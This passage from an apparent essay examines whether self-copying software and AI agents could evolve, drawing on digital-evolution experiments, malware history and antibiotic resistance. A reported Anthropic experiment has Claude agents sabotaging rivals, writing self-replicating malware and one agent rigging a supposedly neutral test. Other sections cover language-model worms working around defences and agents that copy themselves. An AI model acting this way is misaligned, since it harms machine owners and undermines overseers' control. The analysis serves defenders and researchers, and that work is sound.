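Hintze also tried using the model's weights as the genome. The model wrote a program that copied its weights, with occasional random changes, and saved them as its offspring. At the highest mutation rate, about one weight changed per copy, and most populations died out because harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them. In 12 populations, a mutation disabled the line of code that changed the weights, so every copy was exact and evolution stopped. Across all mutation rates, working models'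 average score in the block game rose only from 50 percent to between 57 and 60 percent in up to 5,000 generations. When Hintze stopped exact copies from reproducing, all 80 populations in that test died out.

The models in these experiments had learned almost nothing apart from their own genomes. Hintze also tried a more useful model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, and trained a new model on text it produced. After training on two billion tokens, the offspring copied the genome almost perfectly but had recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests. This took about two days on a data-centre GPU or three on a consumer graphics card. Training a population of 100 offspring on five times as much text would take one consumer card about four and a half years. Copying the weights file takes far less computing and preserves everything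 the model has learned, but the copies are identical.

### Why improvement slows

In most of these worlds, improvement slows down or stops, for reasons that probably differ from one world to another.

Sometimes programs have little left to gain. If only 5.5 percent of a program's offspring are exact copies, perfect copying would multiply the number of exact copies by 18, but if 92 percent already are, it would add only 9 percent more. Avida rewarded nine functions, and the winning programs in the population that the researchers studied most closely eventually performed all nine. A richer environment might have kept them improving for longer.

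Selection can also remove the variation that evolution needs. The minimal ancestor left 43 working offspring out of every 60. A variant that copied itself perfectly would leave 60 for every 43 the ancestor left, or 1.4 times as many. Even if it started as one copy in 1,000, it would outnumber the rest after 21 generations. Losing variation does harm later, when a useful mutation fails to appear. By then the whole population may be exact copiers, which cannot mutate back.

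Animals and plants never evolve exact copying, because more accurate copying takes energy and selection is too weak to remove the last few errors. Exact copying is the easiest option for software, but it leaves the copies vulnerable, since a countermeasure that stops one should stop them all. If defenders changed their countermeasures often enough, any surviving lineages that still varied could regain the advantage. An AI agent can also copy its weights exactly while its notes keep changing, as the agents in Anthropic's inheritance experiment did.

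The long periods without change in Tierra may have occurred because the next improvement needed several mutations that were useless separately, so the population had to wait for a rare combination. Selection for exact copying cannot explain these periods, because the simulated computer kept causing mutations whatever the creatures did. In the Avida experiments, evolution was much harder when intermediate steps brought no reward. If this explanation is right, a population can look stable for thousands of generations and then change within a few, and a worm that had not improved for a year might still improve.

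New abilities also tend to need more code, which eventually brings a population to the error threshold, as probably happened in Tierra. Evolution could continue past that limit only if copying became more accurate as genomes grew, but not so accurate that variation disappeared.

A popular remedy is to give the population opponents that also improve, so the task keeps changing. *Digital Red Queen* tried this, and the warriors still changed more slowly over time, but the result is hard to interpret because the list of old opponents kept growing. A better test would let many lineages evolve at once and replace each other, which Kumar and colleagues suggest as future work.

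### How a closed world differs from the internet

A replicator faces much harder conditions on the internet than in any of these worlds. Tierra gave each new creature a processor, and *Computational Life* ran whatever code the soup contained. A worm has to break into each machine, often past software designed to detect it. Ray and the designers of Avida chose languages in which many mutations are harmless, and their simulators steadily introduced mutations. Real machine code has neither advantage. None of the experiments included people who could notice a growing population and act against all of it at once.

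In other ways, results from closed worlds may understate what could happen. The populations were small, with about 375 creatures in Tierra and 100 models in Hintze's main experiment. If a useful mutation arises once in a billion copyings, it will take an average of 2.7 million generations to appear in a population of 375, but only 500 in a population of two million, the size of the Kimwolf network at its peak. Replicators on the internet could also copy existing code or have a language model write their changes, and new software keeps creating weaknesses for them to exploit.

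People can also use a closed world to breed replicators for release. Hintze thinks it is already possible to breed a small replicator that exploits a security weakness instead of catching blocks. The breeder would choose the target and could easily discard failures. A worm bred this way could be more dangerous than its first ancestor without evolving after its release. Defenders can use the same method, and Kumar and colleagues propose using it to find weaknesses in systems before they go into service.

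## Competition among malware on the internet

Self-copying programs have been removing each other from computers since the 1980s, when a virus called Den Zuk began overwriting copies of the Brain virus. Malware has since become much better at infecting computers and keeping control of them, but programmers made nearly all the improvements.

### Worms that remove other worms

The Blaster worm appeared on 11 August 2003 and got into computers through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had already released a patch and, unusually, e-mailed customers about it, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003). But a security company warned that hundreds of thousands of computers might still be vulnerable. Blaster infected at least 100,000.

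A second worm, known as Welchia or Nachi, began using the same flaw a week later. According to the anti-virus company F-Secure, Welchia shut down Blaster, deleted Blaster's file and tried to download Microsoft's patch. It could also enter web servers through another flaw. The unknown author apparently meant well, since the program stopped working once a computer's clock reached 2004. But Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that Welchia installed the patch improperly, which could leave a machine vulnerable. Bailey, Cooke and colleagues (2005), in *The Blaster Worm*, found that Blaster had persisted despite Welchia, other clean-up efforts and a removal tool from Microsoft.

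Welchia was not the only response to Blaster. Naraine (2003) reported in *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions* that several copycat worms were circulating by 18 August, so more than one programmer had produced a competitor within a week. The next version of Welchia took about six months. Ullrich notes in *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* that it kept both of the earlier version's methods of infecting computers and added others.

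The e-mail worms of 2004 changed faster. Bagle and Mydoom appeared in January, and Netsky, which removed both from the computers it infected, followed in February. The worms' writers insulted each other in their code, and in early March new versions of all three worms came out within hours of one another. Sven Jaschan, the German teenager who wrote Netsky, released more than two dozen versions, roughly one every three days, before police arrested him in May. The people who wrote Bagle and Mydoom remain unknown.

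Three young Americans wrote Mirai, the 2016 malware for routers and cameras. On each device, it shut down rival malware and closed the services that rivals could use to get in. One of the three published the source code at the end of September, and other people soon released their own versions. Two months later, in late November, someone had added a new way into home routers, and the resulting attack disrupted the connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. A competitor called Hajime, discovered in October 2016, also shut other malware out of the devices it infected. Like Welchia, it may have been written by someone who meant to help.

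Analysts have linked Kimwolf, the network of more than two million hijacked devices, to the makers of Aisuru, an earlier network built on Mirai's published code. In December 2025, outsiders took down the addresses from which Kimwolf's devices received instructions, but its operators had a replacement system within weeks. Schneier told Scripps News that hackers already take over connected appliances to mine bitcoin and steal login details. Two mining programs on the same weak processor would each get about half of its time.

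### Why it pays to evict a rival

The epidemic equation with removal shows why a worm can gain by evicting others. Suppose worm A's infection rate β is five times its removal rate γ, so that at equilibrium it infects 80 percent of the vulnerable machines. Worm B then arrives with the same two rates. If B can enter only clean machines, four out of five attempts fail, and each copy causes β/5 = γ new infections per unit of time. That is just enough to replace the copies that owners remove, so B stays rare.

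If B can also remove A, it can infect every vulnerable machine. B then grows at the rate β − γ, or 4γ, as if A did not exist. If infections last ten days on average, B doubles about every 1.7 days. Once B holds 80 percent of the machines, A loses copies five times as fast as it makes them and disappears.

A can prevent this by closing the route it used to get in. B then has no advantage, even if it carries code for removing A. This is presumably why Welchia's author included the patch and Mirai's authors closed the services they had used, although Welchia's author may simply have wanted to protect people.

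Evicting rivals helps a replicator little when they are rare. If A held only 1 percent of the machines, the ability to remove it would make B grow about 1 percent faster. The threat model assumes that replicators occupy enough hosts to hinder each other. The effort that Mirai's developers put into removing rivals suggests that this was already true of badly protected home devices. It may be true much less often on company networks, where administrators clean and patch machines.

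### Evolution with programmers inside the loop

These malware families meet Lewontin's three conditions if the source code is treated as the reproducing unit. Versions differ, some spread better than others, and new versions resemble the code they came from. Programmers introduced the variation, but the network and the defenders did much of the selecting, since no author could decide which version would survive on millions of other people's machines. New versions inherited their traits through leaked, published or copied source code, because a running copy of Mirai passed on exactly what it had received.

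Malware therefore evolves through the people who program it. The pace depends on how quickly a programmer notices a problem and writes a solution, and hardly at all on how quickly the worm copies itself. Blaster made at least 100,000 copies without improving, and one person needed a week to write a program that could remove it. New versions of Netsky appeared every three days, which was fast enough to trouble defenders, but arresting one teenager stopped his contribution.

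People also made the process more creative than blind selection. A programmer who reads about a new flaw can add an exploit for it in one step, without the useless intermediate stages that made complex functions so hard to evolve in Avida. A language model that could do the same work would replace the programmer and leave selection and inheritance unchanged.

Some of the change in malware over the years came from new programs replacing old ones, which did not require any program to improve. *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compares the history of malware to the way one community of plants replaces another after a disturbance. It attributes the replacement of older types to changes in the computing environment, competition among malware, and the response of anti-virus software. Grassland can become forest without the grass evolving into trees, and viruses that infected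 diskettes similarly gave way to e-mail worms that other people had written.

### Changes that nobody wrote

Some malware has also changed without anyone intending it, mostly the macro viruses of the 1990s. Chess reports in *Mushy Mutating Macros* that the NPAD virus had over 70 variants, nearly all produced by copying errors. NPAD survived so many errors because about half of its 100 lines of code rarely ran.

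Many accidental changes removed code. The Rapi virus had a bug that left some of its macros behind when a user saved a file in a particular way. Bontchev explains in *Macro Virus Identification Problems* that the reduced virus could still spread, soon lost more macros and then became stable. Muttik calls this "devolving" in *Macro Viruses* (1999). Losing code does not make a virus more capable, but it might help the virus survive.

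An anti-virus program could create a new variant by mistake. In Bontchev's example, a computer has two viruses, Concept and Dzt, and a removal program detects only Concept. Dzt has already replaced one of Concept's macros with its own macro of the same name. The removal program identifies macros by name, so it deletes that macro along with the rest of Concept but leaves Dzt's other macro, which can spread alone. Bontchev says many of the scanners then on sale would have done this.

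Chess uses the same virus in a hypothetical example of how selection could act on such an accident. If a widely used scanner recognised only one of Dzt's two macros, a copy that had lost that macro would escape detection and spread further than the complete virus. It would keep this advantage until the scanner's maker updated it.

Macro viruses could also acquire code. Many copied their macros by name, so if a different macro with the same name was on the computer, the virus took that one instead and carried it to the next machine. Chess reports that some variants of the Showoff virus contained a macro from Rapi. Muttik describes viruses that had picked up part of ScanProt, a set of macros that Microsoft had released to protect people from Concept. According to Bontchev, when two viruses combined in this way, the result usually behaved very differently from either.

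Viruses have also infected worms on a larger scale, among ordinary program files. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012) reports that the anti-virus company Bitdefender found 40,000 files combining two pieces of malware among 10 million files, or 0.4 percent. As with Pinfi, a virus had infected a worm's program file and the worm then carried it along, which Botezatu thinks most likely happened by accident. The count is of files, so it does not show how many different combinations there were or how well they spread.

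One of the pairs was the virus Virtob and the worm Rimecud, which spread through USB drives, file-sharing programs and chat messages. Some viruses that infect program files cannot spread between computers on their own. When such a virus infects a worm, it gains a way to spread that its author did not give it, and its descendants can spread the same way for as long as they remain in copies of the worm.

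An upgrade to Microsoft Word once gave viruses access to a new environment. Word 97 used a different macro language from earlier versions and automatically converted old macros, including viruses. Bontchev's *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion* explains the ethical problem this created for anti-virus companies. They needed samples to detect the converted viruses, and the obvious way to get them was to convert old viruses themselves, which meant creating new ones. The conversion required no work from virus authors, but it was not a random mutation, because Microsoft's programmers had written the converter.

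Malware has gained new working functions through accidental combinations of code, if a borrowed function counts as new, although a programmer had written each of the parts. There seems to be no confirmed case of malware developing a function that did not already exist, such as a new way into a machine, through errors in its own code. Iliopoulos and colleagues wrote that self-evolving malware "has yet to appear". As far as they knew, people had designed all of the more than 700,000 malicious programs that appeared in 2007.

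This is weaker evidence about recent malware, because most of the documented accidents date from the 1990s to 2012. An accidental variant with a useful new ability could also go unrecognised, because an analyst who finds one will normally assume that someone wrote it, and it may be impossible to tell from the program alone. But Chess expected viruses that people wrote on purpose to matter far more than accidental variants, and every major outbreak described here fits that expectation.

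### Three agents on one code base

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents, without being told to, wrote malware to use against each other. Each trial used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). All three had to translate a program on a fourth machine, each into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour trials per model.

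The agents kept undoing each other's work. With every model tested, they soon treated this interference as deliberate and began to sabotage each other. Agents disabled their rivals' accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing ones, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic describes some of their code as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". It reports how the conflicts ended, but gives no separate figure for how often agents used self-replicating code.

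With Mythos 5, 98 percent of trials (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. In most trials with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the four hours ran out without a resolution. More capable models were not always more peaceful. Some Mythos agents first shut out their rivals and only later restored access and negotiated. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the conflict by testing which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

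The experiment shows that agents can develop eviction, disguise and self-copying code within hours, just because their tasks conflict. Mirai's creators had to work out similar tactics themselves. Anthropic designed the trials after seeing related behaviour in real use, so the problem is probably not limited to the test.

These trials are much weaker evidence that such agents would spread or evolve. The agents wrote self-copying programs as tools, but did not copy their own models to new machines. They already had administrator rights on the shared machine, so they did not need to break in. Each trial also began with fresh agents that inherited nothing from earlier trials. The conflict produced new tactics, but there was no population in which the better ones could become more common.

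Other experiments in the same publication suggest that copies of one model may vary little in behaviour. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. If thousands of copies of a worm ran on the same model, they might try the same attack and fail against the same defence. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models.

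Agents that behave alike can also ruin a resource they all need, much as Slammer's copies blocked each other. In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth, and they requested access up to 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

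## Antibiotic resistance as a model

Programmers made nearly all the improvements in malware, but bacteria have evolved resistance to one antibiotic after another without anyone designing it. Just six years after penicillin was introduced, most *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria sampled in British hospitals were resistant to it (Kennedy and Read, 2017, *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*). People who worry about evolving AI often cite this record. The blog post *Evolving AI* (2026) predicts that AI systems will get around human controls in the same way. Viktor Müller, an author of *Evolvable AI*, said in an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that evolving AI systems would be "particularly hard to control".

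### Resistant bacteria before the drug

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, nearly all of them die, but a few survivors often grow into a new culture that the virus cannot harm. In the early 1940s, biologists still disagreed about whether contact with the virus changed the survivors or whether they had mutated earlier.

In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), Luria and Delbrück pointed out that the two explanations predict different amounts of variation in the number of survivors between cultures. If contact with the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, so similar cultures should have similar numbers of survivors, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) about equal to the mean. If bacteria mutate while the culture is growing, the numbers should vary much more, because a bacterium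 that mutates early leaves hundreds of resistant descendants and one that mutates at the end leaves one or two.

In their largest complete test, they grew 87 cultures to about 240 million bacteria each and spread each culture on a plate covered with virus. Twenty-nine cultures had no survivors, 17 had exactly one and four had more than 200. The mean was 28.6 survivors per culture, and the variance was 6,431. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, fewer than one culture in a trillion would have had no survivors. When they took ten samples from a single culture instead, the mean was 16.7 and the variance 15, so their counting method did not cause the large variation between cultures.

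*What is mutation?* reports that the biologists Joshua and Esther Lederberg later found the same pattern for many antibiotics, and that some bacteria mutate more often under stress. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, suggest that another strain of *E. coli* might have given less clear results, given what biologists now know about bacterial defences against viruses. Some bacteria store fragments of a virus's DNA and pass the resulting immunity on to their offspring, so contact with a virus can cause heritable resistance.

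### The chance that a mutant is present

Let μ be the chance that a cell division produces a resistant mutant. A population that grows from a few cells to *N* cells goes through about *N* divisions. The chance that none of them produces a mutant is (1 − μ)^N, which is very nearly e^(−μN) when μ is small. The chance that at least one mutant is present is therefore

1 − e^(−μN).

Luria and Delbrück used this relationship to measure the mutation rate. A third of their cultures had no mutants, so e^(−μN) was 1/3 and μN was 1.10. With 240 million bacteria per culture, that is about one mutation in 220 million divisions.

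For tuberculosis, *Comparative fitness analysis of D-cycloserine resistant mutants* gives mutation rates of 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ per division for resistance to isoniazid and 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ for rifampicin, the two most common drugs. A patient with active lung disease carries ten million to ten billion of the bacteria.

| Bacteria in the patient | Chance of a mutant resistant to isoniazid | Chance of a mutant resistant to rifampicin |
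|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 10 million | 38% | 3% |
| 100 million | 99% | 27% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 10 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These are probably underestimates, because many bacteria die along the way and the population needs extra divisions to replace them.

Before treatment, a resistant mutant has no advantage and remains rare. Suppose a patient has a billion bacteria, ten of them resistant, and each dose kills 99.9 percent of the others. One dose leaves a million susceptible bacteria, two doses leave a thousand, and three leave one. The ten resistant bacteria are now almost the entire population and face almost no competition for food and space.

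Streptomycin was the first effective tuberculosis drug. In a British trial published in 1948, patients who took it improved impressively at first, but within three months 75 percent had resistant strains, according to *Medical management of genitourinary tuberculosis*.

Strong but incomplete control of a replicator favours whatever survives it. A drug that kills 999 bacteria in 1,000 gives resistant mutants a far larger advantage than one that kills one in ten.

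### Bacteria in a giant dish

In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (2016), Baym, Lieberman and colleagues filmed *E. coli* evolving resistance to the antibiotic trimethoprim. They divided a 120 by 60 centimetre dish into bands, with no drug in the outermost ones. The dose that stops ordinary *E. coli* was multiplied by 3 in the next bands, then by 30, by 300, and by 3,000 in the middle.

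The bacteria spread until they reached a dose that stopped them. They stayed there until a mutant appeared that could grow in the next band, and its descendants spread across that band. After ten days, the bacteria had covered the strongest band, and those taken from it withstood 10,000 times as much trimethoprim as their ancestor. With another drug, ciprofloxacin, the same process took 12 days and raised resistance 100,000-fold. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a similar experiment with ampicillin, in which bacteria crossed five bands within nine days and became more than 400 times as resistant.

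The bacteria never crossed the strongest band when Baym and colleagues put it directly next to the drug-free one. An intermediate band let them adapt, unless its dose was too high. High resistance usually took several mutations, which a bacterium almost never acquires all at once. In a moderate dose, a mutant with one of them could multiply until one of its descendants was likely to gain a second.

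The dish also bears on the sixth step of the argument for the threat model, that some improvements make later ones easier. At least six times, a lineage lost part of its ability to correct copying errors and began to mutate faster. These "mutators" accumulated more than 60 mutations each, compared with fewer than 12 in other lineages, but they reached the highest resistance at about the same time as the others. Most of their extra mutations seem to have made no difference. So a higher mutation rate did not speed up adaptation here, though it might if the next improvement were much rarer.

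### The price of resistance

A resistance mutation often also harms the bacterium, because it alters a useful part of the cell. In the dish, many bacteria that could grow in high concentrations of ciprofloxacin grew only sparsely. Further mutations then restored normal growth without removing the resistance. Baym and colleagues counted more than 500 of these compensatory mutants in a single ciprofloxacin run and more than 50 in a trimethoprim run.

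Many of the compensatory mutants were also more resistant than the bacteria leading the advance, but they arose behind the front, where their relatives had used up the food. When the researchers moved three of them ahead of the front, the mutants grew at doses that the leading bacteria could not tolerate. Whether a mutant spread therefore depended on its location as well as its fitness. A worm's best variants would not be trapped like this if it picked targets from the whole internet, but they might be if it were confined to local networks.

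If a resistant mutant leaves 10 percent fewer offspring than its competitors when there is no drug, its share of the population falls from 99 percent to 1 percent in 87 generations after treatment stops. If it leaves 1 percent fewer, the same fall takes more than 900 generations. If a compensatory mutation has removed the disadvantage, the fall doesn't happen. A small or absent disadvantage may be one reason why many resistant strains, according to *Antibiotic resistance increases evolvability and maximizes opportunities across fitness landscapes*, do not become susceptible again when the drug is gone.

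### Genes from other species

Bacteria can also become resistant without mutating. Many carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that they can pass to their neighbours, including other species. Viruses sometimes carry bacterial genes from one cell to another, and some bacteria take up loose DNA from dead cells. The gene *mcr-1*, which protects bacteria against the last-resort antibiotic colistin, spreads on plasmids. *Understanding and translating evolutionary adaptations in animals exposed to contaminated diets* cites it as a warning against hoping that related drugs will escape resistance.

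Gene transfer changes what *N* means in the formula. If bacteria could gain resistance only through their own mutations, the number of bacteria in the patient would determine the chance of resistance. With gene transfer, the mutation may have happened years ago in a different species on another continent and reached the patient through a chain of transfers.

### When strong control works

Strong control does not cause resistance if no variant survives it, which is easiest to achieve while the population is small. In the table, a patient with 100,000 tuberculosis bacteria almost certainly has no mutant resistant to rifampicin, while one with a billion almost certainly does. Kennedy and Read give the example of HIV, which routinely evolves resistance to zidovudine when infected patients take the drug alone. Yet healthcare workers who took it after exposure, before an infection could establish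 itself, reduced their risk of infection fivefold.

Using several independent measures at once also works, because a single bacterium then has to resist all of them. The chance that one division produces resistance to both isoniazid and rifampicin is the product of the rates for each drug, 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Even among ten billion bacteria, the chance of a double mutant is only about one in 650,000. A single drug can have a similar effect if it attacks two essential targets. D-cycloserine does, and resistance to it arises at a rate of only about 10⁻¹¹ per division, although the rate may also be low because few mutations can produce resistance.

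The product of the rates makes combination therapy look safer than it is, because the mutations do not have to arise in the same division. A bacterium resistant to one drug can multiply before treatment begins, and one of its many descendants can then acquire the other mutation. If the population grows exponentially and resistance has no cost, the expected number of double mutations is roughly

2μ₁μ₂N(ln N − 1),

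where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two mutation rates. For ten billion bacteria this is about one in 15,000, or 44 times the simple estimate. Colijn, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy*, reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. *Insights into the processes that drive the evolution of drug resistance* gives their estimate as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. It also cites a clinical study in which 62 of 1,671 strains, or 3.7 percent, started out susceptible to four drugs and became resistant to at least one during treatment. Real patients sometimes miss doses, which leaves the bacteria facing fewer drugs than the doctor intended.

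Mutators, which are bacteria with unusually high mutation rates, weaken drug combinations further. *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics* studied a strain of *E. coli* that mutates 80 times as fast as usual. The chance of gaining two resistance mutations in one division is therefore 80², or 6,400, times as high, though still only about one in 31 trillion.

Combination therapy has nevertheless greatly improved the treatment of HIV and tuberculosis. Vaccines have an even better record. Kennedy and Read attribute this to the same two conditions. A vaccine acts before the infection has grown, and the immune system then attacks many parts of the microbe at once. After a tetanus booster, for example, a healthy person may have about 100 different antibodies against the toxin. Each person also makes a different set of antibodies, so a mutant that escapes one person's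 immunity has little advantage in the next person.

Smallpox met all the conditions. Vaccination put the virus under strong selection for well over a century, but no strain emerged that could spread among vaccinated people. The virus infects only humans, so it had no animal hosts to survive in (*40 Years without Smallpox*). The last natural case occurred in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Organization reported that vaccination had eradicated the disease (*Development of CMX001 for the Treatment of Poxvirus Infections*).

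The vaccines that failed mostly lacked one of the two advantages. Chickens vaccinated against Marek's disease stayed healthy but still caught and spread the virus, which evolved to overcome two generations of vaccines. Immunity to hepatitis B depends almost entirely on one small region of the virus, and single mutations there let the virus escape. One type of pneumococcus escaped its vaccine by taking up genes from a type that the vaccine did not target. In farmed fish, a bacterium escaped through single mutations even though the vaccine seemed to attack it in several ways, so measures that look independent may share a weakness.

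Kennedy and Read reason mostly from known cases and population genetics. They concede that developers may have succeeded only with vaccines against microbes whose relevant traits evolve slowly, which would make vaccines look better than they are.

### From bacteria to worms

Each part of this account has a counterpart in software.

| Bacteria | Self-copying software |
|---|---|
| Drug | Patch, network filter or detection rule |
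| Mutation | Change to the code or to inherited notes |
| Gene transfer | Code or notes taken from another program |
| Population: up to ten billion in one patient | Infected machines: about two million in Kimwolf at its peak |

An antibiotic attacks bacteria already in the body. A software patch is closer to a vaccine because it prevents infection, and it stops every copy of a worm that relies on the flaw it closes. A half-complete new attack rarely gets a worm in, so a worm facing a patch is like bacteria in the giant dish without its intermediate bands. Detection rules are more like antibiotics, because a copy benefits from hiding even slightly longer.

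For defenders, the worst case is a patch that reaches enough machines to favour worms that can evade it, but too few to wipe out the original worm. Suppose an infected machine infects five others on average before its owner cleans it, while uninfected hosts are plentiful. If half of the vulnerable machines have the patch, that number falls to 2.5 and the worm persists. A variant that can also enter patched machines would have twice as many targets, so selection would strongly favour it. If 90 percent have the patch, the number falls to 0.5. The variant would then have ten times as many targets as the ordinary worm, but the ordinary worm is dying out and will soon produce no more variants.

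**Mutation and code change.** Errors are much less useful to worms than to bacteria. Suppose one copy in a million contains an accidental error and one error in 5,000 lets the worm past the patch. The second figure is taken from the experiments with planted bugs and is a high estimate. Together they give a μ of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per copy, less than a tenth of the rate at which tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to rifampicin.

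If a worm on two million machines halves in number every generation, it makes about two million more copies before it dies out. With the same μ, the chance that any of them escapes is 1 − e^(−0.0004), or about one in 2,500. A tuberculosis population of a billion has a 96 percent chance of containing a rifampicin-resistant mutant. The difference is mostly due to population size, since a single patient can carry 5,000 times as many bacteria as Kimwolf had machines.

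**Gene transfer and shared code.** Gene transfer and code sharing are a better match. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares a bacterium that acquires a resistance gene from another lineage with an AI system that finds useful code on the internet. A gene often works in a new species because nearly all living things read DNA in the same way, but programmers and language models usually have to adapt borrowed code. Defenders can share code too. Once one company writes a patch, millions of machines can install it, but a person who is immune to a disease cannot give that immunity to everyone else.

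**Resistance and growth.** A resistance mutation often slows a bacterium's growth, so doctors can sometimes withdraw a drug and wait for resistance to decline. The same approach would rarely work against a worm, because it can add a second way in while keeping the first, and the extra code makes its file only slightly larger. Withdrawing the defense would also mean reopening the old security hole, which nobody would want to do.

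Doctors can't redesign the human body when a new infection appears, but people defending computers can change the hosts. They can remove the vulnerable program, reinstall a machine from a clean copy or disconnect it. They can also run different software on different machines, so a worm that defeats one defence gains access to only some of them. Kennedy and Read call the medical version, in which doctors give different patients different drugs, a treatment mosaic.

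Several defences on the same machine resemble combination therapy. A worm might have to find a flaw, get past a login and avoid a detection rule. The chance of doing all three is small if the steps are independent, but often they are not. An administrator's password may get a worm past the login and also let it switch off the detection software, just as one mutation let the fish bacterium escape several immune attacks at once.

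Defenders also cannot reach some hosts. Television boxes that no manufacturer updates could be a reservoir from which a worm can return, as animals are for many human diseases, though not for smallpox.

### A replicator that can work out the answer

The comparison so far favours defenders, but it assumes that a worm can adapt only through lucky errors. A worm that uses a language model can study the defence that stopped it and look for a way around it. Suppose each copy has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. A network of Kimwolf's size could run about 133,000 copies of a model like Gemma, so μN would be about 13 and at least one success would be almost certain.

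The result depends heavily on the figure of one in 10,000, which is only an illustration. A small model's true chance against a well-made patch might be zero. The formula also assumes that every attempt is independent. Mutations in different bacteria are independent, but copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, as Anthropic's agents did. So 133,000 copies may improve the odds much less than 133,000 independent attempts would.

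A capable enough model would also remove the advantage defenders get from acting early. Acting early works against bacteria because a small population is unlikely to contain a resistant mutant. If every copy of a model can work out how to get past a defence, even ten copies may be enough to defeat it. Palisade's agents broke into machines and copied themselves without any earlier generations to learn from. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that such self-copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

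Luria and Delbrück rejected the idea that contact with the virus made their bacteria resistant. AI worms, however, may become resistant through contact with a countermeasure, since a copy could find a way around it and pass the solution on. Researchers could test this with a similar experiment, growing many separate populations of agents on isolated networks, introducing the same countermeasure into each, and counting the survivors before they multiply. Similar counts in every population would suggest that copies find the solution when they meet the countermeasure. If most populations had no survivors and a few had hundreds, some lineages probably had the solution beforehand.

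## Whether selection would favour intelligence and harm to people

Replicators that get past one countermeasure after another have become better at leaving copies. That does not automatically make them more intelligent or more harmful to people, though many people who worry about them expect both. The Slammer worm reached nearly every host it could infect without any intelligence, and the harm it did was a side effect of its traffic.

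The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, shows why the three claims are separate. If *z* is any measurable trait and *w* is fitness, the average of the trait changes from one generation to the next by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here w̄ is the average fitness, Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, E is an average over all parents, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when replicators with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is the effect of changes during copying, such as mutations or new notes.

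For the claim about copying, the trait is fitness. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which cannot be negative, so selection pushes average fitness up whenever copies differ in it. Harmful mutations can still push it down through the second term. For intelligence or harmfulness, the covariance can be positive, zero or negative. Suppose half of a population runs a small model and leaves 2.0 offspring per copy, while the other half runs a larger, more capable model and leaves 1.8. The covariance is −0.05, and in one generation the larger model's share falls from 50 to 47.4 percent, so the population gets better at copying but less intelligent on average.

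### Hendrycks's argument from competition

The best-known case for concern is Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The paper is mainly about AI systems that companies and governments choose to use, and only incidentally about programs that spread by themselves. Hendrycks argues that competition may leave natural selection as the main influence on which AI systems survive, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

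Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" when it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would disappear because its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own. In the same sense, he calls an AI system selfish when it takes over a task and leaves a person without a job.

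Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first's can and sometimes more, so they will tend to get better results, and other companies will copy the second company. Careful developers therefore cannot solve the problem alone, because less careful ones will outcompete them.

Selection favours agents that break the law only if the extra options raise their fitness more than the penalties lower it. Those penalties include fines, lost customers and product bans, so the outcome depends on how well people detect and punish violations.

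Hendrycks's argument fits a worm better than a commercial product, because a worm doesn't have to please customers. But when applied to worms, its conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Every successful worm, including Slammer, is selfish in his sense, and being selfish in that sense doesn't imply intelligence or serious harm.

### Danger before human-level intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whose paper on evolvable AI appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, think AI could be dangerous without being highly intelligent. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), quotes their view that the level of complexity at which AI systems can start evolving to become more complex may matter more than the threshold of human-level AI. Biology supports at least part of this, since bacteria and viruses kill millions of people without brains. *Robot Evolution*, a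 paper on the ethics of robots that evolve, argues similarly that robots as intelligent as animals could do significant harm because they have bodies, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do.

Evolving AI could also harm people by using resources they need. Open Forum mentions this alongside domination as one of the catastrophic risks the paper discusses. A program takes processing time, electricity and bandwidth from whoever owns its host, though at present the amounts would be small, even for a worm that spread to as many television boxes as Kimwolf did. Replicators would have to be far more numerous to deprive people of computing in general, but they could block a shared network much sooner, as Slammer did.

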